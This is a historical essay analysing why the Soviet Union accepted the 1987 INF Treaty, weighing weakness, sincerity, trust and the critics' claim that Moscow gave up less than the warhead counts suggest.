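Much of the Soviet weakness had little to do with Reagan. The New Republic's review points out that in the 1970s Moscow supported its armed forces, foreign clients and consumers with income from high oil prices and Western bank loans, both of which it lost in the 1980s. The review also cites the historian Simon Miles, who found that Soviet analysts in 1985 thought American policy would have been the same if Jimmy Carter had won a second term. Carter had already restored funding to several advanced weapons programmes after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Falling oil prices may have done more than American military pressure to weaken Moscow, so pressing another rival harder might not repeat Reagan's success.

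Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, thinks the American build-up worked by changing Soviet beliefs. In the 1970s Soviet leaders were convinced that the "correlation of forces", their term for the overall trend in military, economic and political strength, favoured socialism. The American revival discredited that belief and made it easier for a new leader to try something else. Knopf rejects the best-known account, that Moscow ruined itself trying to keep up, because Soviet military spending never rose to match the American rate.

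This is a more plausible mechanism, but it supports a weaker claim. A government that has lost faith in its old policy may choose any of several new ones, and in the early 1980s Moscow was moving in a dangerous direction. Knopf recounts that in 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told intelligence officers that the Americans were planning a surprise nuclear attack. In the autumn of 1983 the KGB concluded that preparations for such an attack might be in their final stages. Knopf also has doubts because researchers have found that coercive diplomacy, the use of threats to change another state's behaviour, fails much more often than it succeeds.

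Dobrynin, who was at the Washington embassy during Reagan's first term, believed that the president's belligerence had backfired. Wittner writes that Dobrynin, Chernyaev and Gorbachev all denied that American military might had overawed them. Pride gave the former Soviet leaders an obvious reason to say this, and their denial is hard to reconcile with Gorbachev's warning in October 1986 that he would lose another arms race. Dobrynin's view that belligerence backfired fits the record of 1981 to 1983 much better than that of 1986 and 1987.

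SDI, one form of American pressure, may have given Moscow a reason to negotiate, but it also delayed the treaty. Gorbachev stopped making an INF agreement conditional on limits to SDI only after he had become less afraid of the program. If fear of SDI had forced that concession, we would expect him to have made it when he was most afraid.

The evidence that the NATO deployment contributed to the Soviet concessions is much stronger. A Pershing II could reach its target in the Soviet Union in less than 15 minutes, and Gassert and colleagues write that Moscow had no means of stopping it. They quote Gorbachev's memoirs, in which he still described the treaty as removing a pistol from his country's head. If the allied governments had refused the missiles in 1983, the Soviet Union would have got what it wanted without giving up any SS-20s. Its later concessions on shorter-range missiles and on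 Asia also came after the United States claimed the right to match whatever Moscow kept, and the 1983 deployment had made that kind of threat believable. It is hard to see how the two sides could have reached zero without the deployment, although Weinberger and Perle, the Pentagon officials most closely identified with pressure, had not expected it to have that result.

### Why earlier leaders held out

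The three leaders before Gorbachev, Leonid Brezhnev, Andropov and Konstantin Chernenko, also knew the economy was declining. Brooks and Wohlforth cite the historian Mark Kramer, who found the Politburo transcripts of 1980 to 1984 full of anxious remarks about Soviet power. Brezhnev lectured his commanders in 1982 about controlling costs, and all three leaders held down the growth of military spending. During the Polish crisis of 1980 and 1981 the Politburo ruled out sending in troops, and a KGB colleague remembered Andropov saying that "the quota for our interventions abroad has been exhausted". But none of the three accepted the zero option, and Andropov broke off the talks when the American missiles began to arrive.

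Brooks and Wohlforth explain the difference as a delay. People can recognize a trend only after several years, and even then they try familiar remedies first. Much therefore depends on when Soviet leaders recognized the decline. Trachtenberg notes in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* that Wohlforth dated the arrival of new policy ideas among the top leaders to 1982 and 1983, just before Gorbachev took over, which would have left his predecessors barely any time to act.

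This view has some merit, because the earlier leaders did not face the same pressure. Until late 1983 they could still hope that European protest would stop the missiles. Andropov died in February 1984 and Chernenko in March 1985, both after long illnesses. When Gorbachev came to power, the American missiles had been in Europe for less than a year and a half, and Chernenko's government had already agreed to return to the talks. Pressure may therefore have brought the Soviets back to Geneva before there was any new thinking at the top. It did not produce an offer of zero while Chernenko was alive, and nobody can say whether it would have if he had lived another two years.

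Allowing for a delay between pressure and concession weakens the explanation, because it can then fit almost any date. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves call it an open question how long a government would have to wait before the delay counted against their argument.

Thomas Risse-Kappen challenged the pressure account in a 1991 article about INF, *Did "Peace Through Strength" End the Cold War?* His broader study of the end of the Cold War, *Ideas do not float freely* (1994), relies less on timing and argues that theories based on power cannot explain the specific content of the Soviet change. Decline forces a state to make concessions but does not determine which ones.

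Risse-Kappen traces the content of the new ideas to the West. Social democrats in West Germany had developed the idea of "common security", that neither side could make itself safe by making the other less safe, and an international commission took it up in a 1982 report. Western scholars, politicians and arms control advocates passed such ideas on to Soviet reformers through personal contacts and conferences. Risse-Kappen finds that the reformers had little influence until Gorbachev came to power and increasingly relied on them. This would explain why Andropov and Gorbachev could draw different conclusions from the same missiles. Vigil, in *Elusive Equality*, a dissertation on the history of the treaty, likewise stresses new ideas and personal relationships in Gorbachev's decision to stop insisting on nuclear equality.

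The History News Network quotes Gorbachev as saying that the new thinking had "absorbed the conclusions and demands" of scientists, physicians and antiwar organizations. But he had good reason to flatter the Western public, and the statement concerns his general outlook, not the treaty specifically. In the Soviet records of February 1987, the European public appears mainly as an audience to win back after the nuclear test. The peace movements may even have hindered a settlement at first by encouraging Moscow to wait. They probably did more for the treaty after 1985, when they had failed to stop the missile deployments and the Soviet leader wanted to please them.

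Pressure was probably necessary for the treaty, at least in the form of the missiles in Europe, but it was not sufficient. Leffler, in *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018), argues that Reagan's goodwill and evident wish to negotiate reassured Gorbachev and kept him on course, while many of Reagan's advisers distrusted the Soviet leader and overestimated the strength of his regime. Snyder (1988) reported that Gorbachev and his aides saw the United States as innately hostile but believed that Soviet restraint and concessions could make it less aggressive. A leader who believes this may well concede under pressure, but he expects the pressure to ease in return. If the Americans had answered every concession with a larger demand, they would have given Gorbachev's critics in Moscow good evidence that he was wrong.

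## The view that the concessions showed a sincere change of aims

People who believe that Gorbachev's aims had really changed can point to the unequal cuts, but better evidence for their case is his offer in the spring of 1987 to accept more inspections than the United States wanted. A weak state may have to give up missiles, but weakness does not oblige it to make an offer like that, and earlier Soviet leaders had guarded their military secrets as closely as their weapons.

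Reagan had proposed a test of Soviet sincerity a year earlier. Some of his advisers wanted to dismiss Gorbachev's January 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons as a publicity stunt, but Reagan preferred to welcome its goals and negotiate the details. "If it is a publicity stunt it will be revealed by them," he wrote in his diary on 3 February, in an entry that Savranskaya and Blanton quote. By 1987 the details in dispute were how much each side would give up and how each could check on the other.

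### Giving up numerical equality

Soviet negotiators traditionally insisted on numerical equality, especially in reductions. Moscow's offer of equal reductions in the autumn of 1983 followed that rule. Less than four years later, Gorbachev was defending disproportionate cuts before the Politburo, and he had given up the SS-23 against the wishes of his generals.

By itself this proves little about his aims, because the United States claimed the right to match any missiles he kept. But the change went beyond INF. During the Washington summit in December 1987, Akhromeyev discussed conventional forces with the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he admitted for the first time that there were "imbalances" in Europe, including a Soviet advantage in tanks and an American one in combat aircraft. Moscow had to acknowledge its advantage before it could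 negotiate it away.

Gorbachev had also begun to see how his country looked from outside. At the end of March 1987, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, told him in Moscow that Europeans felt threatened by the Soviet military posture and remembered the invasions of Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Savranskaya and Blanton write that her explanation moved him and that he mentioned it repeatedly when the Politburo discussed military doctrine. Before Reykjavik, he had already told colleagues that the Americans would never accept proposals that weakened their security. Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, treat that remark as a sign of "security dilemma sensibility", the ability to see that one's own actions may frighten a rival. A negotiator with unchanged aims might have said the same, since he too would need to know what the other side could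 accept, but Gorbachev's response to Thatcher is harder to explain in that way.

### The offer of inspection "anytime, anywhere"

American officials assumed that the Soviet Union would cheat on arms control agreements, so they demanded intrusive checks. Soviet officials replied that agreements needed some mutual trust to begin with. In 1981 the diplomat Viktor Israelyan told a disarmament committee in Geneva that verification should not rest on "total distrust". An official at the CIA (1985) called the Soviet Union "neurotic about secrecy and deception" and asked the agency's director why anyone would want a deal with it that depended on on-site inspection. Time reported in 1987 that the Soviets had never seriously considered such inspections before Gorbachev.

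Gorbachev first conceded on-site inspection in 1986, at a conference in Stockholm on making military activity in Europe more open. After the Chernobyl nuclear disaster that April, he instructed his negotiator, Oleg Grinevsky, to accept it. The General Staff, the defence ministry and the KGB strongly opposed this, and the generals evidently saw it as a serious concession. According to Wheeler and colleagues, Akhromeyev repeatedly accused Grinevsky of "state treason" at Politburo meetings.

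In March 1987 the United States added verification measures to its draft INF treaty. They included "inspection and a permanent presence" at key installations, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. seeks on-site policing of N-missiles pact*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Unveils Plan to Verify Missile Cuts* reported that the Americans had held the measures back to consider objections from allies, particularly West Germany, whose bases would be open to Soviet inspectors.

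Some officials in Washington argued for inspections "anywhere, anytime". A recollection of the talks in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) describes this as a deliberately unrealistic demand by people who wanted no treaty. It would have allowed Soviet inspectors to search the White House basement. Some of its supporters expected Moscow to refuse, as with the zero option in 1981.

Moscow took up the idea instead. In late March it announced proposals that, according to Savranskaya and Blanton, introduced the "anytime anywhere" principle and went well beyond what the United States was proposing or willing to accept. Elsewhere in the same chapter they write that the Soviets surprised the Americans by accepting the idea, which fits better with the account that it began in Washington. On 14 April Gorbachev offered Shultz a verification regime that again went further than the Americans were prepared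 to go. Nine days later the Soviet delegation in Geneva presented a draft treaty with on-site inspections, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nitze on INF Terminology*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects New Soviet Proposal* quoted the delegation's deputy leader, Alexei Obukhov, as promising "verification and inspection everywhere". In June Moscow agreed to open its missile factories and storage sites.

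By September the Americans were asking for much less than access everywhere. According to Kieninger, their new proposals set a quota of inspections at sites each side had declared, plus short-notice visits to certain suspect sites connected with intercontinental missiles. The Americans were just as cautious in the talks on strategic weapons. On the day Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber, and Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that."

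Moscow may have made its offer because it expected Washington to back away, just as the drafters of the abolition plan had expected a refusal. It also wanted inspections of its own, and in April Shevardnadze called for inspections of ships carrying cruise missiles, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. But even if the offer was a bluff, the resulting treaty let American inspectors into Soviet bases and factories for 13 years.

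### What the treaty let inspectors see

The Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* describes the treaty's verification rules. The two governments exchanged data on their missiles and sites. Between 30 and 90 days after the treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, each side carried out baseline inspections to check the other's figures. Inspectors also watched the destruction of the missiles, most of which were blown up or cut in half. During the first three years, each side could make up to 20 short-notice visits a year to designated sites. Each could also monitor specified missile factories to check that they made no new missiles, and Reagan boasted at the signing that inspection teams would live on each other's territory. Each side also monitored the other by satellite, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with the satellites or conceal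 missiles from them. The right to inspect ended on 31 May 2001.

Inspectors could also visit missile bases in other countries. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that these countries had to consent because they were not parties to the treaty. The five NATO countries concerned did so in an agreement signed in Brussels on 11 December 1987, and East Germany and Czechoslovakia in notes to the United States, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*.

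Soviet officers seem to have applied the inspection rules generously. Roland Lajoie, in *The INF Treaty*, describes leading a team from the American On-Site Inspection Agency to Kapustin Yar, a missile test site near Volgograd, to see the first Soviet missile destroyed. The inspectors had complete access during their preliminary inspection. Shevardnadze later wrote that he had not heard a single complaint that inspections had compromised anyone's security. The inspections may therefore have done Moscow less harm than the generals had feared, but the generals could not have known that in advance.

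In January 1988 the Los Angeles Times commentary *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* called inspection "oversold" and said that it was in the treaty for political reasons, because Reagan and others had persuaded the public that earlier treaties were unverifiable. Visits to designated sites could not rule out missiles hidden elsewhere, so the treaty's inspections are weaker evidence of Soviet intentions than the offer of access everywhere would have been if Washington had accepted it.

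### Openness as evidence of intentions

A government that plans to hide missiles loses more from inspection than one that means to keep its word. It loses the chance to hide them unnoticed, while the other gives up mainly some privacy. Accepting inspection can therefore be a costly signal, an action that reveals intentions because a state with hostile aims would be less willing to take it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd has built a formal model of such signals. Inspection is also harder to undo than the destruction of missiles, since a government can replace the missiles with other weapons but cannot take back what inspectors have seen.

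Secrecy had been especially useful to the Soviet Union when it was weak. In *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, Greiner recounts how the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev threatened London and Paris with missile attacks in 1956, and calls this an outright bluff. A leader can bluff like this only if his rivals do not know what weapons he has. If Gorbachev had given way only because of weakness, one might expect him to have agreed to cuts but resisted inspection.

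However, Gorbachev could not have had the treaty without accepting inspection. Dewey (1987), in *The Verification Issue*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, pointed to past Soviet violations and called verification perhaps the most critical element of any new treaty. A leader who badly needed an agreement would have had to accept inspection whatever his aims. Weakness can thus explain why Gorbachev accepted what Washington asked for, but it less easily explains why he offered more than that.

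Soviet openness also had limits. In October 1987, six months after Obukhov had promised inspection everywhere, officials in Moscow privately recommended that the government conceal the true range of the SS-23. Whatever Gorbachev intended, much of the Soviet bureaucracy was still used to keeping secrets.

Several Americans who dealt with Gorbachev thought the change was real. Jack Matlock, the American ambassador in Moscow, saw the new Soviet position on verification as a symbol of the growing trust that made the treaty and further arms control possible. In December 1987 Shultz told NATO foreign ministers that the change in the relationship with Moscow was "profound", though he did not expect the Russians to "roll over and be nice to us". Many of their colleagues in Washington were less convinced.

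Reagan was more guarded in public. At the signing ceremony he quoted the Russian proverb "trust, but verify", and Gorbachev replied with a smile, "You repeat that at every meeting." A government could follow the proverb and accept verification either because it trusts its rival or because it does not.

### Trust as an explanation

Wheeler and colleagues argue that Gorbachev accepted inspection because he had come to trust Reagan. A government that lets inspectors in makes itself vulnerable, and its leader will take that risk only if he expects the other side not to exploit it. Gorbachev therefore had to judge whether Reagan meant well and could deliver what he promised. On the usual American view, by contrast, governments need more inspection the less they trust each other.

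In Wheeler and colleagues' account, the summits in Geneva and Reykjavik convinced Gorbachev that Reagan meant well. Chernyaev claimed that after Reykjavik Gorbachev never again spoke about Reagan to his close advisers the way he had before. Gorbachev was less sure that Reagan could deliver, since the Republicans had lost the Senate and he thought hawks in the administration still wanted nuclear superiority. If the talks failed, he would have nothing to show the hardliners at home. Wheeler and colleagues accept that economic decline helped Gorbachev win support for his policy, but they doubt that every Soviet leader would have responded to it the same way. Viktor Grishin and Grigory Romanov, his closest rivals for the leadership in 1985, would most likely have taken a more competitive approach.

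The timing supports this account only in part. Gorbachev accepted inspections at Stockholm before Reykjavik, while he was disappointed with Reagan's answer to his abolition plan. Wheeler and colleagues leave open whether he would have done so without having met Reagan in Geneva. In April 1987 he was still accusing the American administration of "very real extortion from its partner". Wheeler and colleagues take this as a sign that he feared Reagan was losing ground to the hardliners. They may be right, but the theory becomes hard to test if any complaint by Gorbachev can count as a complaint about the people around Reagan.

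Greiner, who cites their chapter, makes the stronger claim that the superpowers would never have withdrawn the missiles if the two leaders had not come to trust each other. Much of his evidence concerns the preceding four decades, when new weapons, first-strike plans and nuclear threats kept each side afraid of the other. That evidence helps explain why disarmament had failed for so long, but not how much of the change in 1987 was due to trust.

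Forsberg (1999), in *Power, interests and trust*, tries to separate trust from weakness by comparing two later disputes. In 1990 Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could belong to NATO, but he never gave Japan the disputed Kurile Islands. Germany was not more powerful than Japan, Japan could offer more economic aid, and the islands mattered less to Moscow than Germany did. If weakness alone explained his concession on Germany, he should have given way to Japan too. Forsberg argues that Kohl had won Gorbachev's trust by keeping his promises of help, while Japan insisted on a commitment to return the islands before it would seriously discuss cooperation. Forsberg also discusses a simpler explanation, that Gorbachev was much weaker at home by April 1991 and less able to make another concession.

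Forsberg's history also implies that if Gorbachev made the INF concessions out of trust, it was not trust in Kohl. Kohl had compared him to Goebbels in 1986, and the two men became friendly only in 1989. Yet Gorbachev committed himself to the global double zero in July 1987, before Kohl had promised to give up West Germany's Pershing IAs.

Gorbachev's growing trust in Reagan does not by itself show that his own aims had changed. Savranskaya and Blanton say more about Soviet aims, concluding that Soviet leaders accepted such unequal cuts and such openness because they saw the treaty as a first step towards a world without nuclear weapons and a partnership with the United States to end the Cold War. A plan that Gorbachev dictated in May 1987 for his first conversation with Reagan in Washington supports this conclusion, as it already went far beyond INF to strategic, chemical and conventional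 weapons and to regional conflicts.

### Successors, other weapons and later memories

Even if Gorbachev was sincere, someone else could have replaced him. This risk was more serious if, as some argue, Grishin or Romanov would have acted differently, because Soviet policy then depended on one man. The treaty gave the Americans some protection, since a successor could not have brought back the destroyed missiles and would have had to expel the inspectors to build new ones at the monitored factories. The inspections outlasted the Soviet Union by almost ten years.

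Gorbachev's sincerity in 1987 did not show what a Russian government would do a generation later. The treaty was of unlimited duration, but in the mid-2000s Russia began to talk of leaving it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2017 American officials said that Russia had deployed it. Russia denied any violation. Dan Coats, the American director of national intelligence, later said that Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. By his account, the two sets of tests together gave Russia a mobile missile with a range that the treaty banned.

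A government may also be sincere about one kind of weapon and not about others. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan recalled concluding in May 1986 that Moscow had made no real progress on American complaints that it was violating earlier agreements. Removing nuclear missiles from Europe also suited the Soviet generals who hoped to exploit their conventional superiority, so the treaty alone was not proof that Moscow had given up that hope.

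There were signs that Soviet aims had changed. In June 1986 the Soviet Union proposed cutting conventional forces in Europe by 25 per cent, and Akhromeyev complained in February 1987 that the Americans had never responded. At the Washington summit Gorbachev offered to stop sending arms to Central America if the United States did the same. But these were only offers, and he did not announce the withdrawal from Afghanistan until about two months after the summit, or the large cut in Soviet troops until December 1988. When the treaty was signed, observers had good reason to test Gorbachev's intentions in other fields, but could not yet be sure of them.

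Much of the evidence for trust comes from accounts written after the Cold War ended peacefully. Wheeler and colleagues themselves point out that Gorbachev's 1996 memoirs do not match what he said at the time. In the memoirs he called his April 1987 meeting with Shultz a "milestone" and wrote that Shultz had genuinely wanted to keep up the dialogue. But in 1987 he told the Politburo that Shultz brought nothing new and was "too closely connected to the military-industrial complex".

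Chernyaev's recollections of the trust between the two leaders need similar caution. On 16 December 1987, just after the Washington summit, he wrote to Gorbachev of Reagan's "incompetence" and said that the people around Reagan held the real power. Gorbachev left this out when he reported to the Politburo the next day and spoke very favourably of Reagan, but by then he had a treaty to defend. The 1987 records support the claim that Gorbachev wanted wider disarmament more strongly than the claim that he trusted Reagan.

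## The view that Moscow gave up less than the numbers suggest

The explanations from weakness and from sincerity both depend on the Soviet Union having made a large sacrifice, which many American critics of the treaty doubted. Henry Kissinger wrote in Newsweek on 12 October 1987 that the Soviet Union was "not in the habit of making unequal agreements". William Clark, a former national security adviser, sent the article to Reagan, and the copy is now in the Reagan Library (1987). Soviet defenders of the treaty also had reason to discount the missile count, because in return Moscow had got rid of the American weapon it feared most. If either group was right, the unequal cuts are poorer evidence of Soviet weakness or sincerity than they seem, since a strong and hostile government might also have accepted a good bargain.

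### What the Pershing II threatened and the SS-20 did not

In his memoirs, Gorbachev called the Pershing II a "pistol held to our head." Its speed alarmed Moscow. The Soviet Union and Western peace movements put its flight time at five to eight minutes, while NATO's experts calculated 15 to 20. Gassert and colleagues trace the difference to the Warsaw Pact's weaker reconnaissance, which could confirm a launch only after about ten minutes. So even on NATO's figures, Soviet leaders would have had only five to ten minutes to decide what to do.

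The Pershing II's range mattered because a missile that could reach Moscow might kill the Soviet leaders before they could order retaliation. The West German government always maintained that the missile could not fly that far. According to Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, this made the American idea of converting Pershing IIs into shorter-range missiles awkward for Bonn. Moscow could argue that if engineers could shorten the missile's range by removing a stage, they could lengthen it just as easily.

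Philip Towle noted in the London Review of Books in early 1988 that Soviet leaders had responded to the threat to their command centres by warning that they might launch their missiles as soon as they detected an attack. A false alarm could then have started a war. Removing the Pershings gave Soviet leaders more time to think, which also made Americans safer.

The SS-20 could reach Alaska and the Aleutian Islands, but not the American mainland. Davis (2012) summarizes Soviet officials' complaint that the American missiles in Europe could strike their country and therefore added to the strategic forces already aimed at it. By this reasoning, Moscow removed a threat to its homeland by giving up weapons aimed mainly at America's allies. Moscow got the better deal if only the security of the two superpowers counts. The exchange looks much more balanced if the safety of Western Europe counts as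 an American gain, as it should, since the United States had promised to defend it.

Moscow gained mostly time to react. Soviet territory was still exposed to the American strategic arsenal, which Towle put at some 13,800 warheads, and the treaty eliminated none of them.

### Why Jack Kemp opposed a six-to-one exchange

Jack Kemp, a Republican congressman running for president, gave the fullest statement of the American case against the treaty in *INF Arms Control*, a speech to the Heritage Foundation on 22 May (Kemp 1987). He first explained why the deal looked so attractive. Under the terms then on offer, each side would keep 100 warheads. By Kemp's count, the Soviet Union had 1,400 warheads deployed on its SS-20s and SS-4s, and the United States had 316 on its Pershing IIs and cruise missiles. Moscow would therefore remove 1,300 and Washington 216, a ratio of "more than six-to-one" (1,300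 ÷ 216 = 6.02).

This ratio is a poor measure of a deal's value because it depends on where both sides stop. If they had gone to zero, they would have removed 1,400 and 316 warheads, a ratio of 4.4 to one. If they had stopped at 300 each, they would have removed 1,100 and 16, or almost 69 to one. The ratio therefore looks best for the United States when it keeps nearly all its missiles and lets Moscow keep just as many. Kemp wanted both sides to go to zero, which would have lowered the ratio he quoted but removed more of the missiles he was worried about.

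Kemp's main objection was that Moscow could cover the same targets with other weapons. It could aim a small fraction of its intercontinental missiles at Europe, and NATO planners had always assumed that some were meant for this. He described the SS-25, a new mobile intercontinental missile, as an advanced SS-20 with a third stage, and said that some SS-25s already stood at former SS-20 sites. He also complained that the Soviet Union would keep its ground-launched cruise missiles while the United States destroyed its own.

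The final treaty removed the last of these complaints by banning such cruise missiles on both sides. The argument about intercontinental missiles remained valid, but it applied to both countries, since American strategic weapons could also hit the Pershings' targets. It also raises the question of why NATO went to so much trouble over the SS-20 if other Soviet missiles could do the same job.

Kemp's second concern was that the Soviet advantage in conventional forces would matter more with fewer nuclear weapons in Europe. He put the Warsaw Pact's lead at three to one in tanks, tactical aircraft and artillery, and calculated that NATO would need about 90 more divisions to match it. The American share would be 18 divisions, more than the whole US Army had at the time. Akhromeyev, however, claimed that the West was ahead in combat aircraft.

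Kemp also expected the treaty to weaken support for SDI, even though Gorbachev had separated the two subjects. He thought opponents of SDI would ask why the United States could make concessions to get an INF treaty but could not compromise on missile defence. He doubted that voters would pay for new weapons after watching "treaty signing ceremonies, summit handshakes, and self-congratulatory smiles". Not all the critics shared this worry. Nixon had angered the White House that April by calling the missile shield a "myth", according to a press digest in the Reagan Library's *News Summaries* (1987).

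Kemp set four conditions for a treaty. It had to eliminate the missiles worldwide, set equal limits on shorter-range missiles while letting NATO deploy more if necessary, allow inspection of suspect sites on demand, and require the Soviet Union to come down to the American level before the United States destroyed anything. Gorbachev met the first condition in July. But Kemp had said that a treaty that met all four might still be against American interests, so no Soviet concession on missiles alone was likely to satisfy him.

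### The fear of decoupling

Kemp's objections to the treaty overlapped with those of Nixon, Kissinger and Brent Scowcroft. Nixon and Kissinger, who wanted Moscow to give up its conventional advantage as well, had warned in April that the agreement could divide the United States from its allies. Edward Rowny, Reagan's adviser on arms control, publicly endorsed much of this criticism. "Why focus on Gorbachev's agenda?" he asked. Scowcroft was irritated with Howard Baker, the White House chief of staff, because he thought Baker was telling Reagan that the domestic political benefits of a deal were too great to pass up.

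They feared that Western Europe's defense would be decoupled from American strategic forces. NATO's strategy of "flexible response" depended on being able to answer a Soviet attack in steps, from conventional weapons up to American strategic missiles. In 1978 a West German diplomat, Klaus Blech, told American officials that if one of these steps was missing, the West would run out of medium-range weapons first in a nuclear war confined to Europe. It would then have to decide whether to use strategic weapons well before Moscow faced a similar choice. If Moscow expected an American president to refuse, it had less reason to fear starting the war. Missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory provided the missing step.

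On this logic, NATO needed the missiles whether or not the Soviet Union had SS-20s. *The zero option and NATO's dual-track decision*, a journal article, quotes a report that NATO officials prepared for ministers in September 1979, which called arms control "a complement to, not a substitute for" new missiles. But NATO governments lacked the political will to rule out a zero option, and their public statement left out or softened parts of the strategic argument. The critics of 1987 were defending a position that the alliance had held in private for years and never properly explained to voters.

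It also follows that warhead counts are the wrong measure of what Moscow gave up. In November 1987 Bernard Rogers, who had recently retired as NATO's commander, said the test was whether NATO could still hit enough important Soviet targets after the treaty, and that it could not (Stars and Stripes, 1987). Kissinger thought Moscow had accepted the larger cut to separate the United States from its European allies, which it had wanted to do for a generation. A European leader had told him after Reykjavik that the missiles were "a corset that ties Germany to the West".

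The weakness of this argument is that nobody could measure how closely the missiles tied the United States to Europe. Kemp conceded that no one in the West had questioned the tie before the missiles arrived, and that 300,000 American troops would stay in Europe along with many other nuclear weapons. But he argued that removing the missiles after such a bitter fight to put them in would look like a withdrawal. American officials had not always thought the missiles essential, either. In 1977 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, had asked whether strategic and battlefield weapons would be enough.

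The Europeans had some reason to worry. Gassert and colleagues write that Washington was relieved to be free again to decide how to respond to a Soviet attack, without being drawn into a nuclear exchange from the start. Decoupling was therefore partly an American gain that left the allies worse off, and missile counts do not reflect it.

### West Germany and the weapons of shorter range

The dispute was sharpest in West Germany, over the shorter-range missiles. Alfred Dregger, who led Kohl's party in parliament, and Manfred Wörner, the defence minister, opposed removing them all. In a personal letter to Kohl on 19 April 1987, Wörner argued that the only missiles left would have ranges below 500 kilometres and would destroy only German territory, in the East or the West. He argued that Germany would then stand alone in the next quarrel over new missiles. Politicians in his party used the slogan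 "the shorter the nukes' range, the deadlier for the Germans", in Geiger's translation.

These politicians had defended the American missiles against huge protests, and now the United States disagreed with them. Kohl wanted both superpowers to reduce their shorter-range missiles to an equal low level above zero, while Hans-Dietrich Genscher, the foreign minister, wanted to eliminate them. Genscher and his party argued that the Soviet Union would have to destroy far more of these missiles because it had far more, and that the West would lose credibility if it rejected what it had demanded for years. Most voters agreed with them.

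Genscher focused on how many missiles would be removed, while Wörner focused on where the remaining ones would land. Both had their facts right, but Shultz told the allies in April that the only alternative to zero was deploying new American missiles, which made it much harder for Bonn to hold out for Kohl's compromise.

Helmut Schmidt, who had first raised the alarm about the SS-20, did not join the critics. The title of his May 1987 article in Die Zeit called the zero option "in the German interest".

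### Shultz's reply and the case for ratification

Shultz wrote in TIME's *A Reply to Nixon and Kissinger*, "We should collect our winnings". He thought the Soviet Union was agreeing to what the West had asked for and that it made no sense to refuse. At a press conference on 23 April he addressed decoupling, arguing that America's strategic forces could counter any Soviet threat without missiles in Europe. Kohl complained bitterly to the Belgian prime minister that the Americans were now repeating the peace movement's old argument.

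Kohl had a point. If strategic forces had been enough all along, his government had taken a great political risk in 1983 for weapons that Europe did not strictly need. Shultz could have replied that the missiles had served their purpose by bringing Moscow to accept zero, but this justifies them only as a bargaining chip, and the allies had been told that they were also part of NATO's defences.

The Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (1987) granted in a New York Times article, *Why Say NO to 1,500 Warheads?*, that the treaty amounted to less than many of its advocates claimed. But he thought that removing the threat from more than 1,500 Soviet warheads was "clearly worth doing", and that the treaty might draw attention to the imbalance in conventional forces. Towle thought the United States could fill some of the gap with more aircraft and sea-launched cruise missiles, and that the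 remaining nuclear weapons in the region were more than enough to deter an attack.

Some evidence supported Allison's hope. In May 1987 the Warsaw Pact had proposed talks on the imbalances in conventional forces, in which the side with the advantage would make the reductions. Kissinger expected such offers and distrusted them. He wrote that even if Moscow withdrew two divisions for every American one, Soviet troops would still be close to Western Europe and the Americans an ocean away. He was right about the geography, but his objection would apply to almost any agreement on troops, including one that made a surprise attack much harder. Kieninger credits the INF Treaty with opening the way to negotiations on conventional forces.

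Despite their objections, Nixon, Kissinger and Scowcroft all wanted the Senate to approve the treaty once Reagan had signed it. Scowcroft told reporters that rejection would traumatize the allies. According to the Los Angeles Times, he said it would show them that Washington had been "not too smart" in negotiating the treaty and could not keep its word. Kissinger argued that European voters no longer supported keeping the missiles, so the negotiations had "already created a new reality" whatever the Senate did.

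This gave Moscow an advantage. By accepting an American proposal, Gorbachev made it almost impossible for NATO to keep its missiles, even before anyone signed a treaty. Kemp described this as calling NATO's bluff. The alliance had created the problem for itself in 1981 by making an offer that many of its strategists did not want the Soviet Union to accept.

### The Soviet officers who saw a surrender

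Many Soviet officers, by contrast, thought the treaty was a bad bargain because Moscow gave up too much. Gassert and colleagues report that some of them worried about East Asia, as well as the unequal numbers and the loss of the SS-23. The treaty bound only the two superpowers, so China could keep building the types of missiles that Moscow was giving up. Moscow may have meant its SS-20s in Asia mainly for use against China, but it received nothing from Beijing for destroying them.

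The officers' anger weakens Kissinger and Kemp's argument. If the treaty had been a clever way to exploit Soviet conventional superiority, the General Staff should have been pleased with it, since its own plan for nuclear abolition had relied on that advantage. Instead, Akhromeyev told Shultz that the deal was lopsided. This reaction makes it unlikely that the Soviet military saw the unequal cuts as a trap for the West, though the officers may have been too attached to their missiles to see what they had gained, or may have resented the way Gorbachev had overruled them.

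### Five ways to measure the cost

Much of the disagreement came from people measuring different things.

| Measure | Soviet Union | United States | Larger sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles destroyed | 1,846 | 846 | Soviet, 2.2 to 1 |
| Warheads removed (American estimate, September 1987) | More than 1,500 | 348 | Soviet, at least 4.3 to 1 |
| Share of all nuclear weapons | 3 to 4 per cent for both countries together | 3 to 4 per cent for both countries together | Small for both |
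| Threat given up | Missiles that could hit Western Europe and Asia | Missiles that could hit Soviet territory within 20 minutes | American, if only the superpowers count |
| Prestige | Lost its claim to numerical equality, but Gorbachev gained public credit | Won the zero option, but worried some allies | Unclear |

In the missile count that makes the Soviet Union look generous or weak, a new SS-20 with three warheads is equal to an old SS-4 with one. The count also includes missiles that were not ready to fire. The United States eventually destroyed 677 intermediate-range missiles, more than twice the 316 it had deployed in the spring of 1987.

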